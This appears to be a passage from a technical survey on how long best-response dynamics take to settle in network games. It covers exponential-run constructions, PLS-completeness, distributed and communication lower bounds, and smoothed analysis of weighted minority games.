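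Their network has pathwidth 3, and some of its payoffs depend on three agents at once. They conjecture that with two actions and a slightly simpler network, of treewidth 2 (a related measure that also allows branching), there is always some short sequence of moves after which play settles.

### Agents who switch only against near-unanimity

In a separate paper on weighted minority games, Papp and Wattenhofer (2019) show that runs can still be exponentially long among reluctant agents when weights are unrestricted. This holds for every threshold below 100%, for example when agents switch only if 99% of their neighbourhood by weight plays the same action as they do.

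They give weights to agents instead of edges, so a conflict with a heavy neighbour counts for more. Giving each edge a weight equal to the product of its two agents' weights leads to the same behaviour, so the result also holds for weighted edges.

The main example has a threshold just under five sixths. Six "control" agents are all neighbours of six lighter "base" agents, and the control agents are so heavy that five of them can make a base agent switch. Suppose that five control agents play 0 and one plays 1. The base agents then play 1. If four of the five control agents playing 0 switch, five play 1, and the base agents switch to 0. With a suitable choice of four control agents to switch each time, the base agents switch six times while each control agent switches only four times. The base agents then make the control agents of the next level switch, and the number of switches grows by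 half with each level.

The base agents all switch together, but the control agents have to switch in a particular order. Papp and Wattenhofer therefore link each base agent to a control agent on the next level by a "storage chain", a path of five agents, each of whom responds only to the agent above. When the top agent switches, it comes into conflict with the second. The second can resolve this by switching, which moves the conflict one place down. A chain can hold four conflicts at different places and release them one at a time, so its bottom agent can make its four switches whenever the sequence requires them.

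At higher thresholds, the same design needs larger groups, with longer chains to match, and the number of switches grows more slowly. With a threshold of 95%, each group has 20 control agents, and the number of switches grows by a factor of 20/18 per level. With 99%, each group has 100, and the factor is 100/98. Each level contains two groups with opposite starting actions. By this count, doubling the run takes about 100 more agents at the five-sixths threshold, 5,000 at 95% and 680,000 at 99%. The growth is exponential in every case, but a network of a few hundred people who all have a 95% threshold would be too small for even one level of this design.

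So far, play lasts exponentially long only if an adversary chooses the movers. Papp and Wattenhofer then proved the same exponential bound for a "benevolent" player who picks movers to end play as soon as possible. They added small groups of agents that work like logic gates and let a step happen only when the previous one is complete. Other agents form a chain that records how far the procedure has got. Letting the benevolent player move several agents at once saves little time, because some individual agents have to switch exponentially often. The number of neighbours per agent stays below a fixed limit throughout.

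### How few neighbours are enough

Michel and Scott's limit of four neighbours is the lowest possible for their kind of game, since Poljak's quadratic bound applies to a limit of three. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy showed in November 2026 that three are enough if agents may also have private preferences. This is consistent with Poljak's bound because a private preference works like an edge to a neighbour who never moves, so an agent with three neighbours and a preference is under four influences.

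One construction starts from Michel and Scott's network, in which only the first and last agents of a level have four neighbours. It replaces the direct edges to the first agent with nine agents that compute whether the number of agents 2, 4 and 6 playing 1 is odd or even. Five more agents pass the last agent's action on to agents 3, 5 and 7. Several agents can now have a profitable move at the same time, but these moves are independent of each other, so every order leads to the same total of (39 × 3^k − 35)/2 moves. The network is larger, with 22 agents per level instead of eight.

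The next table compares the all-exp networks at about 100 agents.

| Network | Restrictions | Agents | Moves in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel and Scott | Two actions, at most four neighbours | 100 | 3,188,642 |
| Kaznatcheev and Volgering | Two actions, pathwidth 3, some payoffs shared by three agents | 96 | 40,950 |
| Heimann and colleagues, November | Two actions, at most three neighbours, private preferences | 93 | 1,562 |
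| Heimann and colleagues, November | Two actions, payoffs shared by up to three agents, at most two such groups per agent | 98 | 524,282 |
| Heimann and colleagues, October | Five actions, agents on a path | 101 | 9.0 × 10^15 |

Run length grows exponentially in all five designs, but at this size and one move a second, the runs range from under half an hour to hundreds of millions of years. The number of agents a design needs per level matters as much as the factor by which each level multiplies the run. The path has by far the longest run, even though each level only doubles it, because a level has only two agents.

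The construction on the path gives agents more actions, where other constructions give them more neighbours. One agent in each level cycles through its five actions in order. While it plays the second action, the level below runs forwards, and while it plays the fourth, the level below runs backwards. The agent can leave either action only when the level below has finished. Each level returns to its starting point once for every two times the level below does. Heimann, Hoang and Hougardy first found a version with six actions, then asked ChatGPT-5.6 Sol whether the idea could work with five, which led to the version described here.

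On paths with three or four actions, some runs are exponentially long, but nobody knows whether there are starting profiles from which every run is that long.

### Wide-ranging weights and parts that reset other parts

The bound from the range of the potential requires all of these designs to have payoffs of very different sizes. In the layered networks, agents on a lower level must also respond to the level above even when their neighbours on their own level favour the opposite action, so the upper level must have larger weights. The weights therefore grow with each added level, eightfold in Michel and Scott's network and by more than that in the opinion game.

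The designs must also make part of the network repeat its run. That part cannot do this by itself, because each of its moves raises the potential and it would have to return to a profile with lower potential. A heavier part has to reset it, and takes a loss in doing so. In the 12-agent example, agent 2 gains 56 on its edge to agent 1 when it moves, but loses 40 on its edge to agent 3 and 8 on its edge to the base pair. The base pair then gains 1 and 6 in its two moves, and agent 3 gains 1. These gains add up to the 8 that agent 2 lost on its edge to the base pair. Agents 4 and 6 each give up another 8 in the same way, which makes the second and third runs possible. Papp and Wattenhofer's benevolent version uses special heavy agents called pacers, which switch back and forth to return the gates below them to their starting state.

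The range of tie strengths in a real network limits how many levels such a design can have. If the strongest tie is at most 1,000 times as strong as the weakest, Michel and Scott's construction can have one level, and its agents make 14 moves. If the ratio can be as high as a million, the construction can have five levels, with 44 agents making 1,454 moves.

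## Lower bounds that apply to whole classes of learning rules

In the exponentially long runs described so far, agents only make moves that benefit them immediately. People and software can also remember past play, signal their intentions, or accept a loss now to reach a better outcome later. A rule that uses these abilities might avoid the delay, but the limits below apply to every rule.

| What limits the agents | Rules covered | Unproved assumption | Worst-case time to a stable profile |
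|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Any rule that a computer can simulate quickly | Finding local optima is hard in general | More rounds than any polynomial in n |
| Distance | Any rule that uses information from only a fixed number of steps away | None | At least of order log n rounds in the minority game |
| Private payoffs | Any rule under which agents start out knowing only their own payoffs | None | Exponentially many rounds if payoffs depend on everyone's actions |

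### Computing a stable profile by any method

A program that knows all the payoffs can simulate all n agents as they follow a learning rule. If each choice takes polynomial time to compute and the agents reach a stable profile in polynomially many rounds, the program finds that profile in polynomial time. So if no polynomial-time program can find a stable profile, no rule whose choices take polynomial time to compute can reach one in polynomially many rounds, even with memory, messages or a central planner. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016), in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria*, quote Kamal Jain's version of this argument.

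Theorists here use the class PLS (polynomial local search), which Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced in 1988, instead of NP-completeness, the usual evidence that a problem has no fast program. Under standard assumptions, a problem is easier than the NP-complete ones if its solution is guaranteed to exist and easy to check, as Roughgarden (2017) explains for Nash equilibria in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*.

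A problem is in PLS if it has three polynomial-time programs. One produces a starting solution, another calculates the value of any solution, and the last finds a better solution one small change away or reports that there is none. In the weighted minority game, a solution is a profile, its value is the potential, and a small change is one agent switching. The task is to find a local optimum, here a stable profile, by any method.

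A PLS-reduction from problem P to problem Q consists of two polynomial-time translations. The first turns each instance of P into an instance of Q. The second turns solutions of that Q instance back into solutions of the P instance, and it must turn every local optimum into a local optimum. A problem in PLS is PLS-complete if every problem in PLS reduces to it, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one complete problem would give one for every problem in PLS.

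In CircuitFlip, the first problem known to be PLS-complete, the task is to find an input to a Boolean circuit such that no single bit flip improves the number the circuit outputs. Schäffer and Yannakakis proved in 1991 that the weighted minority game is also PLS-complete, using networks in which some agents have very many neighbours. Elsässer and Tscheuschner later proved that the game remains PLS-complete when every agent has at most five neighbours.

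Elsässer and Tscheuschner's proof uses agents to simulate a circuit. It builds on Monien and Tscheuschner, who showed how to turn any circuit into a network where each agent has at most four neighbours. In every stable profile of that network, certain output agents play exactly what the circuit would compute from the input agents' actions. Other agents in the proof compare two binary numbers. The neighbours of such an agent come in pairs. The two edges to a pair have equal weight, which is at least twice the weight of the edges to the next pair. If the two members of a pair play different actions, their edges cancel out, so the agent responds to the heaviest pair whose members agree. Comparing long numbers takes many neighbours, so Elsässer and Tscheuschner replaced each comparing agent with a group of agents that have at most five neighbours each.

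When each agent has three neighbours, Poljak's quadratic bound on settling time makes a stable state easy to find. Elsässer and Tscheuschner left open whether it is also easy with four neighbours. Michel and Scott's four-neighbour network does not answer this question, because a computer can find a stable state of that network quickly.

Whether finding a stable profile in a coordination game is PLS-complete depends on which games the term covers. If every edge simply rewards matching, the profile in which everyone plays 0 is stable, so no search is needed. The PLS-complete class consists of games with a common payoff on each edge, which also includes minority games, where agents do better by differing from their neighbours.

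Letting agents randomise makes the task easier in theory. According to *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026), finding an approximate mixed equilibrium of a potential game is complete for the class of problems in both PLS and PPAD, where PPAD captures the search for mixed equilibria in general games. No polynomial algorithm is known for these problems either. The difficulty arises when the approximation must be very fine, because the potential bound already limits the number of moves if agents ignore all but large gains.

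### What is proved and what is only believed

Ganian, Hoang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Parameterized-Complexity Framework for Finding Local Optima* that researchers widely believe PLS-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. But nobody has derived this from better-known conjectures such as P ≠ NP. If the belief is wrong, a planner who knows the payoffs could quickly find a stable profile in every weighted minority game and tell the agents to play it.

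The all-exp results need no assumption, so agents who make only improving moves would still be slow from some starting profiles. Schäffer and Yannakakis devised a stricter kind of translation, the tight PLS-reduction, that carries the all-exp property from one problem to another. It marks a set of profiles in the new game, including all the stable ones. When play passes from one marked profile to the next, the corresponding play in the original game advances by at most one move. Runs in the new game are therefore at least as long as the corresponding runs in the original.

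Tight reductions also preserve the difficulty of predicting where play can end. Monien and Tscheuschner proved that computing a stable profile that play can reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete for networks with at most four neighbours per agent. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, including all of NP. Predicting which stable profile the agents will reach may therefore be harder than finding an arbitrary one.

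Even when a short route to a local optimum exists, it can be hard to find. If the nearest optimum is k moves away and there are about n possible moves at each step, trying every sequence of k moves takes time of order n^k. Ganian and colleagues proved that, for two general families of local search problems, no algorithm can find the route in time f(k) times a fixed power of n unless the complexity classes FPT and W[1] are equal, which most theorists doubt. Here f may grow quickly, but the power of n does not depend on k.

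They also proved that local search in these families is fast if there are only a few distinct weights. For example, in a minority game where each agent has at most d neighbours and only k different weights occur, an agent chooses by comparing two sums of at most d weights, and only a limited number of such comparisons exist. We can therefore replace the weights with whole numbers that lead to the same choices and whose size depends on d and k but not on the number of agents, n. The potential bound then implies that the number of moves grows at most linearly with n. So if an organisation distinguishes only weak, medium and strong ties, adding members cannot cause exponential delays as long as the number of ties per member stays the same.

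### What an agent can learn in t rounds

Suppose 100 agents are on the path with weights 1 to 99, and agent 100 has a private preference so strong that it ignores its neighbour. Everyone else's best response is still to copy the agent on their right, so in the only stable profile everyone plays the action agent 100 prefers. If all agents act at the same time and see only their neighbours, nothing agent 100 does can affect agent 1 for 99 rounds. Agent 1 therefore cannot reliably choose that action before then, whatever learning rule it uses.

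The LOCAL model of distributed computing generalises this argument. In each round, every agent sends a message of any length to each of its neighbours and then does any amount of computation. After t rounds, its choice can depend only on what lies within t steps of it. Since the model does not limit computation, lower bounds in it need no assumption about which problems are computationally hard.

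Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues (2023) apply such bounds to best response in *On the Convergence Time in Graphical Games* by simulating it in the LOCAL model. Agents move one at a time in their version of best response, but all at once in the LOCAL model. The simulation handles this difference in two stages.

- The agents first choose labels so that no two agents within two steps of each other have the same one. If nobody has more than Δ neighbours, Δ² + 1 labels are enough, which is ten for Δ = 3. This stage takes O(log* n) rounds. The function log* n counts, roughly, how often one must take the logarithm of n before the result is no more than 1. It grows so slowly that it is only 5 for the number of atoms in the observable universe.
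- All agents with label 1 then best-respond at the same time, followed by those with label 2, and so on. No two agents with the same label are neighbours, so the outcome is the same as if they had moved one after another. With ten labels, ten LOCAL rounds reproduce one round of best response.

If best response always settles within T rounds, a LOCAL algorithm can find a stable profile in O(log* n + T) rounds. So if no LOCAL algorithm is that fast, best response cannot always settle within T rounds.

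Balliu and colleagues showed in 2019 that finding a stable profile of the equal-weight minority game in the LOCAL model takes at least order log n rounds with a deterministic algorithm, and at least order log log n with a randomised one. Both bounds hold even on trees where agents have three neighbours. The log n lower bound for best response when all agents start with the same action comes from the deterministic bound. For a random start, Hirvonen and colleagues get a lower bound of only order log log n rounds, because a simulation that begins with random actions is a randomised algorithm.

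These bounds are far below exponential. For a million agents, log₂ n is about 20 and log₂ log₂ n is about 4.3. If each agent has three neighbours, the potential argument gives an upper bound of 1.5 million moves in the same game. Hirvonen and colleagues acknowledge that actual convergence may be far slower than their bounds.

An argument based on distance cannot give an exponential bound. After as many rounds as there are steps between the two most distant agents, every agent can have learned the whole network from messages, and each can compute the same stable profile. On a connected network of n agents, this takes at most n − 1 rounds. Distance hardly limits agents who are all within a few steps of each other, which is why the results require a fixed limit on the number of neighbours.

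The bounds apply to many rules besides best response. Under these rules, an agent may use everything it can find out within a fixed number of steps and process that information in any way.

Sometimes a cleverer rule avoids the delay. In the colouring game, each agent picks one of k colours and earns 1 if none of its neighbours has the same colour, and 0 otherwise. With Δ + 1 colours, every agent can always find a free one, and best response settles in one round. With Δ colours or fewer, it can take on the order of n rounds, because one agent's switch can start a chain of switches across the whole network. But for exactly Δ colours, Hirvonen and colleagues give a LOCAL algorithm that finds a stable profile in O(log* n) rounds, with a total payoff close to the maximum. They can also redesign the game so that best response settles in one round.

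### Agents who know only their own payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's choices depend only on its own payoff function and on what everyone has done so far. Such rules suit markets, where a firm usually knows its own costs better than its competitors'. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) lists best response as an example, along with fictitious play, in which agents respond to how often others have chosen each action. Under a completely uncoupled rule, agents see only their own past actions and the payoffs they received.

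Under an uncoupled rule, agents can learn about each other's payoffs only by watching each other's actions. If each agent has two actions, an action conveys at most one bit, so n agents convey at most n bits per round. If finding a stable profile requires B bits of communication, it takes at least B/n rounds. Results in communication complexity give lower bounds on B that hold even if agents have unlimited computing power and want to cooperate.

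Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, proved that B can be exponential in n. They used a standard problem in which two parties each hold a set of items and must find out whether the sets overlap. In the worst case, the parties must exchange as many bits as there are possible items. Hart and Mansour took the 2^n profiles of a game as the items and split the agents into two halves, each holding one of the sets.

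If the current profile is in a half's set, everyone in that half earns 2. Otherwise, two of its members play the game between a conformist and a nonconformist for payoffs of 0 or 1, so one of them always wants to switch. A profile is therefore stable only if it is in both sets. Agents who could find a stable profile, or show that none exists, would also solve the original problem, so they must exchange at least 2^n bits. For 20 agents, that is 1,048,576 bits, which take at least 52,429 rounds at 20 bits a round.

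Hart and Mansour also studied games in which every sequence of improving moves ends, so that a stable profile always exists. With four actions per agent, the agents still need to exchange on the order of 2^(n/2) bits. Exponential communication can therefore be necessary even when a stable profile is sure to exist, although not knowing whether one exists could cause much of the difficulty in the earlier example. For two-action games, the expected amount of communication is also exponential under some probability distributions over games, so the two-action results do not depend on a rare worst case chosen in advance.

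Babichenko and Rubinstein extended the bound to approximate equilibria and to rules that use randomness. They proved that for some fixed tolerance ε, every uncoupled rule needs 2^Ω(n) rounds to reach an approximate mixed equilibrium in some two-action games. This holds even if a fraction ε of the agents may play anything.

Babichenko and Rubinstein's proof starts with a line hidden in a graph with exponentially many nodes. Two parties each hold part of the information about its route, and they must communicate a great deal to find an end of it. The proof turns the line into a continuous function f, built so that any approximate fixed point, where f(x) is close to x, can be used to find an end. It then constructs a game in which one side chooses x and wants to match the other side's choice y, while the other side wants y to match f(x). In equilibrium, x, y and f(x) must nearly coincide, so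 agents who reach an equilibrium have found an end of the line.

*Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Göös and Rubinstein, 2018) raised the lower bound for two players with N actions each to N^(2−o(1)) bits, where o(1) shrinks to zero as N grows. One player could send its whole payoff table in about N² bits, and the bound means that no method can do much better.

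Some uncoupled rules reach equilibria by exhaustive search. Agents that notice they are doing badly pick new actions at random until everyone is satisfied. The lower bounds imply that any uncoupled rule takes exponentially long in the worst case.

These bounds are much weaker for sparse networks. In Hart and Mansour's games, an agent's payoff depends on everyone's actions, so with n agents and two actions each, its payoff table has 2^n entries. An agent with four neighbours needs only 32 entries, which it can send to the others in a reasonable time.

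In Michel and Scott's network of 84 agents, best response takes 354,290 moves. Each agent has at most four edges, and 36 bits are enough to encode the weight and sign of each edge. If everyone can see all actions and already knows who is linked to whom, the agents could use their actions as a code to announce their weights over 144 rounds, then all compute and play the same stable profile in round 145. This rule is uncoupled and fast, but agents would have to ignore their payoffs for 144 rounds, which people seem unlikely to do without a prior agreement. Announcing the weights would not be enough on networks where computing a stable profile is itself hard.

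### Correlated equilibrium as a faster target

Agents can reach a correlated equilibrium much sooner. Suppose a mediator draws a profile from a known probability distribution and privately tells each agent which action to play. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain on average by disobeying, given what it was told and assuming that the others obey. Every stable profile is a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator always draws that profile. In a coordination game, tossing a coin to decide whether everyone plays 0 or everyone plays 1 is also a correlated equilibrium.

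Agents do not need a real mediator. Under regret matching, an uncoupled rule by Hart and Mas-Colell that Talebi describes, an agent that has just played action j looks back at all the rounds in which it played j. For every other action k, it calculates the average regret

R(j, k) = (1/t) × Σ [u(k, others' actions) − u(j, others' actions)],

where t is the number of rounds so far and the sum covers the rounds in which it played j. It then switches to k with probability R(j, k)/μ if the regret is positive, and never switches to k if it is not. The constant μ is large enough to leave some chance of playing j again. If all agents follow this rule, the long-run frequencies of the profiles converge to the set of correlated equilibria in every finite game.

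Hart and Mansour note that several such rules reach approximate correlated equilibria quickly in all games, and prove that the communication needed grows only polynomially with the number of agents. The payoff tables are just as large as in their exponential lower bounds, so table size cannot explain why Nash equilibria are slow to reach. They suggest that the difference is partly mathematical, because a correlated equilibrium only has to satisfy finitely many linear inequalities, while a Nash equilibrium is a fixed point of a nonlinear function.

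Göös and Rubinstein compare how much two players with N actions each must communicate to find different kinds of approximate equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium takes nearly N² bits, while O(N log N) bits are enough for a correlated equilibrium. For N = 1,000, that is about a million bits against ten thousand, ignoring constants. A fixed power of log N is enough for a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which agents must decide whether to obey their instructions before hearing them.

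Agents that converge quickly to a correlated equilibrium may still never stop switching actions. If a conformist and a nonconformist use regret matching, each of the four profiles occurs about a quarter of the time in the long run. In Talebi's simulations of this game, play remained unstable even when averaged over windows of 200 rounds. A correlated equilibrium can therefore help predict average payoffs or traffic, but fast convergence to one does not mean the members of a network will soon agree on a technical standard.

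### Results that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many lower bounds in computer science used to depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. According to ETH, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0.

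In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published refutations of the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a deterministic algorithm, found by one of its internal AI models, that can also count the satisfying assignments. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^O(n log log n/√log n), up to a polynomial factor. For every fixed positive c, this is less than 2^(cn) once n is large enough, but it is far more than polynomial.

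Neither the PLS-completeness proofs nor the belief that PLS-complete problems have no polynomial algorithm depends on ETH. The all-exp results, the LOCAL bounds and the communication bounds need no complexity assumption. Ganian and colleagues' result on short routes assumes that FPT and W[1] differ. ETH implies that they differ, so its failure removes one argument for the assumption, but Computational Complexity points out that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false.

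Babichenko and Rubinstein, and Göös and Rubinstein, both cite an earlier theorem by Rubinstein about approximate mixed equilibria of two-player games with N actions per player. It says that a computer needs roughly N^(log N) time to find one, which is more than any polynomial, but it assumes "ETH for PPAD", a similar hypothesis about PPAD problems. The new algorithms do not directly refute that hypothesis, because they speed up 3-SAT without speeding up every problem in NP. But it was modelled on a hypothesis that turned out to be false, so Rubinstein's theorem is no longer strong evidence that these equilibria are hard to compute.

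## Testing whether slow cases survive small changes in payoffs

Exponentially long runs need precise weights. In Michel and Scott's 84-agent network, edges of weight 1 break exact ties between edges up to five billion times heavier. Real payoffs are rarely that precise, so it matters whether such a run stays exponentially long when every weight changes slightly.

Smoothed analysis addresses this question. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it in the early 2000s to explain why the simplex method, a standard way of solving linear programs, is fast in practice even though it takes exponential time on some specially built inputs. They proved that the method's expected running time becomes polynomial after small random changes to any input. The best-response process in the weighted minority game, which computer scientists call FLIP and use to search for large cuts, also usually stops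 quickly despite being slow on some inputs.

### How the noise enters the weights

An adversary picks the graph and a probability distribution for the weight of each edge. All weights lie between −1 and 1, and a negative weight rewards matching. The adversary can centre each distribution anywhere, but its density may not exceed a limit φ. The weights are then drawn independently and stay fixed during play. If the adversary wants a weight of 0.3 and φ is 50, the closest it can get is a uniform draw between 0.29 and 0.31.

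Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos (2024), in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, describe the two extremes of φ. At φ = ½, every weight is uniform over the whole range, so the adversary has no influence on it. As φ goes to infinity, the adversary regains full control and the analysis becomes worst-case analysis.

The bounds apply to the longest possible run on the drawn weights, so they hold for every starting profile and every order of single moves, even if the adversary chooses both after seeing the weights.

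### Why a long run of tiny gains is unlikely

When an agent switches, its gain is a sum of the weights on its edges, each with a plus or a minus sign. Once all but one of these weights are fixed, the gain lies between 0 and ε only if the last weight falls in an interval of length ε, which happens with probability at most φε. An agent with Δ neighbours has at most 2^Δ patterns of signs. The probability that any of the n agents can ever make a move that gains less than ε is therefore at most n · 2^Δ · φε.

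If every move gains at least ε, the potential argument shows that the run takes at most m/ε moves, where m is the number of edges. For 100 agents with four neighbours each and φ = 50, this gives at most 1.6 billion moves with probability 99%. Giannakopoulos and colleagues use the argument to bound the expected number of moves by O(2^Δ · n · m² · φ). This bound is polynomial if Δ grows no faster than log n, because 2^Δ is then at most a fixed power of n.

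When each agent has hundreds of neighbours, 2^Δ is so large that some tiny gain probably exists. Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin proved that even then, a long run cannot consist only of tiny gains. In *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019) review their argument, which has the following steps.

1. The potential has a range of at most 2n². A very long run must therefore contain a block of 5n consecutive moves that all gain less than ε.
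2. The gains in a block also depend on agents who do not move in it, and these could be playing any of up to 2^n combinations of actions. To remove them, the proof adds up the gains from two successive moves by the same agent. Suppose an agent has edges of weight 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 to A, B and C, and plays the same action as A and B. Switching gains it 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.6. If A then switches too, the agent can gain 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.4 by switching back. The total is 1.0, twice A's weight, and the weights of B and C have cancelled out.
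3. If r of these sums are linearly independent, the probability that they all lie between 0 and ε is at most (φε)^r.
4. Every block of 5n moves contains a stretch of some length ℓ with at least about ℓ/log n independent sums.
5. There are at most n^ℓ sequences of ℓ movers, and 2^ℓ combinations of starting actions for them. If ε is 1/(φ · n^(C log n)) for a large enough constant C, the probability in step 3 is so small that, with high probability, no such stretch exists at all.

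Every 5n moves then raise the potential by at least ε, so play stops within φ · n^O(log n) moves. This bound is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

### Bounds for different networks

Chen and colleagues lowered the general bound to φ · n^O(√log n) by deleting selected moves from a block before counting the independent sums, which leaves more independent sums per remaining move. They also constructed a sequence for which step 4 cannot be improved without such deletions.

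These results describe how settling time grows with the number of agents, so they are of little use for a small network. With 100 agents, n^(c·log₂ n) is smaller than the trivial bound of 2^n only if the constant c is below about 2.3.

*Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time* (Angel, Bubeck and colleagues, 2016) gave the first polynomial bound, O(φ⁵ · n^15.1), for complete graphs with arbitrary weights, where every two agents share an edge. *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems* (Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran, 2018) reduced it to O(φ · n^7.83). We cannot extend this result to a sparse network by giving its missing edges a weight of zero, because those weights would receive noise too, and unconnected agents would then influence each other slightly.

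*Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* (Schwartzman, 2023) gives the newest bound for sparse networks. The bound depends on the arboricity α, the smallest number of forests (graphs without cycles) into which the edges can be divided. A network can have low arboricity even if a few hubs have thousands of neighbours, as in many models of growing social networks. Schwartzman sorts the agents into layers so that each agent has few neighbours in its own layer and the layers above it. The proof then uses pairs of moves by the same agent with no move by a lower-layer neighbour in between, so only a few weights remain in each sum.

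| Network | Edges that receive noise | Bound on the number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Any graph | Existing edges | φ · n^O(√log n) |
| At most Δ neighbours per agent | Existing edges | O(2^Δ · n · m² · φ) |
| Arboricity at most (log n)^(1−δ), for a fixed δ > 0 | Existing edges | φ · n^O(1/δ) |
| Complete graph | All pairs | O(φ · n^7.83) |

Schwartzman calls a polynomial bound for all graphs a major open problem, and Michel and Scott also list it as open.

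The proven bounds are probably far too high. Bibak and colleagues report a conjecture by Angel and colleagues that the number of moves on complete graphs grows almost linearly with n. Liu and Kunisky (2025), in *Empirical universality and non-universality of local dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model*, simulated play with random weights on all pairs. When the agent with the largest gain moved at each step, the number of moves grew roughly as n^1.1. This fits the conjecture, but the simulations covered only that order of moves and did not include an adversary.

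### More than two actions

With k actions, each edge has a table of k² payoffs. In *Smoothed Efficient Algorithms and Reductions for Network Coordination Games*, Boodaghians, Kulkarni and Mehta (2018) add independent noise to every payoff. For fixed k, they prove that settling time has a polynomial bound on complete graphs and a quasi-polynomial bound on all graphs.

Giannakopoulos and colleagues bound the expected number of moves by 3 · k^(4Δ+6) · n · m² · φ. The bound is polynomial if Δ is fixed, however many actions there are, or if k is fixed and Δ grows no faster than log n. The number of neighbours therefore affects the bound more than the number of actions does.

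The formula can be loose. On the five-action path by Heimann and colleagues, 101 agents make about 9 × 10^15 moves in the designed run, while the formula with φ = 50 allows 9 × 10^17. Counting the possible gains directly gives a tighter bound. An agent has 20 possible switches and its two neighbours have 25 combinations of actions, so there are at most 50,500 different gains in the whole game. By the same reasoning as for two actions, play stops within about 5 × 10^10 moves with probability 99%.

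If each edge has only one weight, which both agents earn whenever their actions differ, the bound falls to O(3^Δ · n · m² · φ) and no longer depends on k. The same bound holds if they earn the weight whenever their actions match.

### Adding noise to the 84-agent network

With ten levels, Michel and Scott's network has 84 agents who make 354,290 moves, and its edge weights range from 1 to about 17 billion. Suppose we raise or lower every edge weight by a random amount of up to 17 million, which is 0.1% of the largest weight.

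| Part of the network | Heaviest edge on its path | Moves in the designed run |
|---|---|---|
| Level 10 | 7.5 billion | 8 |
| Level 9 | 940 million | 24 |
| Level 8 | 117 million | 72 |
| Level 7 | 15 million | 216 |
| Levels 1 to 6 | 1.8 million | 235,872 |
| Base pair | 7 | 118,098 |

On level 7 and below, the noise can exceed the weight of every edge on the path. An edge with weight 7 can end up anywhere between about −17 million and 17 million, so it is about equally likely to reward matching or differing. These levels contain 58 of the 84 agents and account for all but 104 of the moves. With the noise added, they form a small network with random weights of similar size. A typical gain is about as large as a typical weight, and the network has 92 edges, so play should settle within roughly a hundred moves each time a higher level disturbs it.

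The general bound for networks with at most four neighbours per agent cannot show this, because it allows 36 billion moves for this network and this amount of noise.

Far smaller errors also disrupt the higher levels. Agent 3 on level 10 has two edges of weight 5.4 billion, to agents 2 and 4, and must wait for a signal through an edge of weight 1. If the edge to agent 2 is heavier by more than 1, agent 3 can move as soon as agent 2 moves, without the signal. If the edge to agent 4 is heavier by more than 1, agent 3 never moves, because agent 4 moves only after agent 3 does. The level then stops partway through its run.

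If errors are instead proportional to the weights, at up to 1% of each, they disrupt the timing only above level 1. The heaviest tied edges on level 1 weigh 40 each and can differ by at most 0.8, which is less than the signal, so that level still works as designed. The tied edges on level 2 weigh up to 320 and can differ by up to 6.4, so at least one agent there will usually stop waiting for its signal.

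### Three agents who move together

Noise no longer rules out long runs if several agents can switch at once whenever this raises the potential. But Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) prove a quasi-polynomial bound, φ · n^O(log¹⁰ n), for up to two agents switching at a time on a complete graph, in *Smoothed Complexity of SWAP in Local Graph Partitioning*. They assume that two agents never switch together when one of them would raise the potential more by switching alone.

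Michel and Scott found networks on which runs can still last 2^Ω(√n) moves when up to three agents may switch at once. The weights and starting profile are uniformly random, so the adversary chooses only the graph and the order of moves.

The construction has k levels with two "counter" agents each. No two counter agents are neighbours, but each has many other neighbours. The adversary first has some of these neighbours make ordinary profitable moves, chosen to set how much each counter agent will gain by switching. With the right signs, a sum of many random weights can come extremely close to almost any target, so the adversary can make the gains almost exactly 1 on level 1, ⅓ on level 2, 1/9 on level 3, and so on. Switching back lowers a counter agent's payoff by the same amount.

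With two levels, both agents on level 2 can switch first, each gaining ⅓. An agent on level 1 then switches while both agents on level 2 switch back, which raises the potential by 1 − ⅔ = ⅓. Now an agent on level 2 can switch and gain ⅓ again. Each added level at least doubles the length of the run, as each added digit does in a binary counter.

Two of the three agents lose in every such joint move. Self-interested agents would need compensation to take part, so the result applies better to a team with a common goal, or to a program searching for a large cut, than to independent agents.

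The theorem shows that long runs exist, but an adversary has to choose them. These runs include joint moves in which one agent would have raised the potential more by switching alone. Michel and Scott note that always choosing the move with the largest gain avoids the long run in their example. They leave open whether that rule, or choosing at random among the improving moves, is fast on every network, and what happens on complete graphs. Their example does not work with two agents at a time, because pairs drawn from agents who are not neighbours can make only O(n²) improving moves.

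The networks must also be very large. With the constants in the proof, k levels need more than 1,200k² agents and guarantee 2^(k−1) moves. At 20 levels, that is about half a million agents and half a million moves, or about one move per agent.

### When real payoffs do not fit the model

The model adds noise on the same scale to strong and weak ties. But if people misjudge each tie by a percentage of its strength, the weakest ties receive very little noise. In the 84-agent network, a 1% error on the weakest tie corresponds to a φ of almost 10^12, which is so large that a bound multiplied by it is useless.

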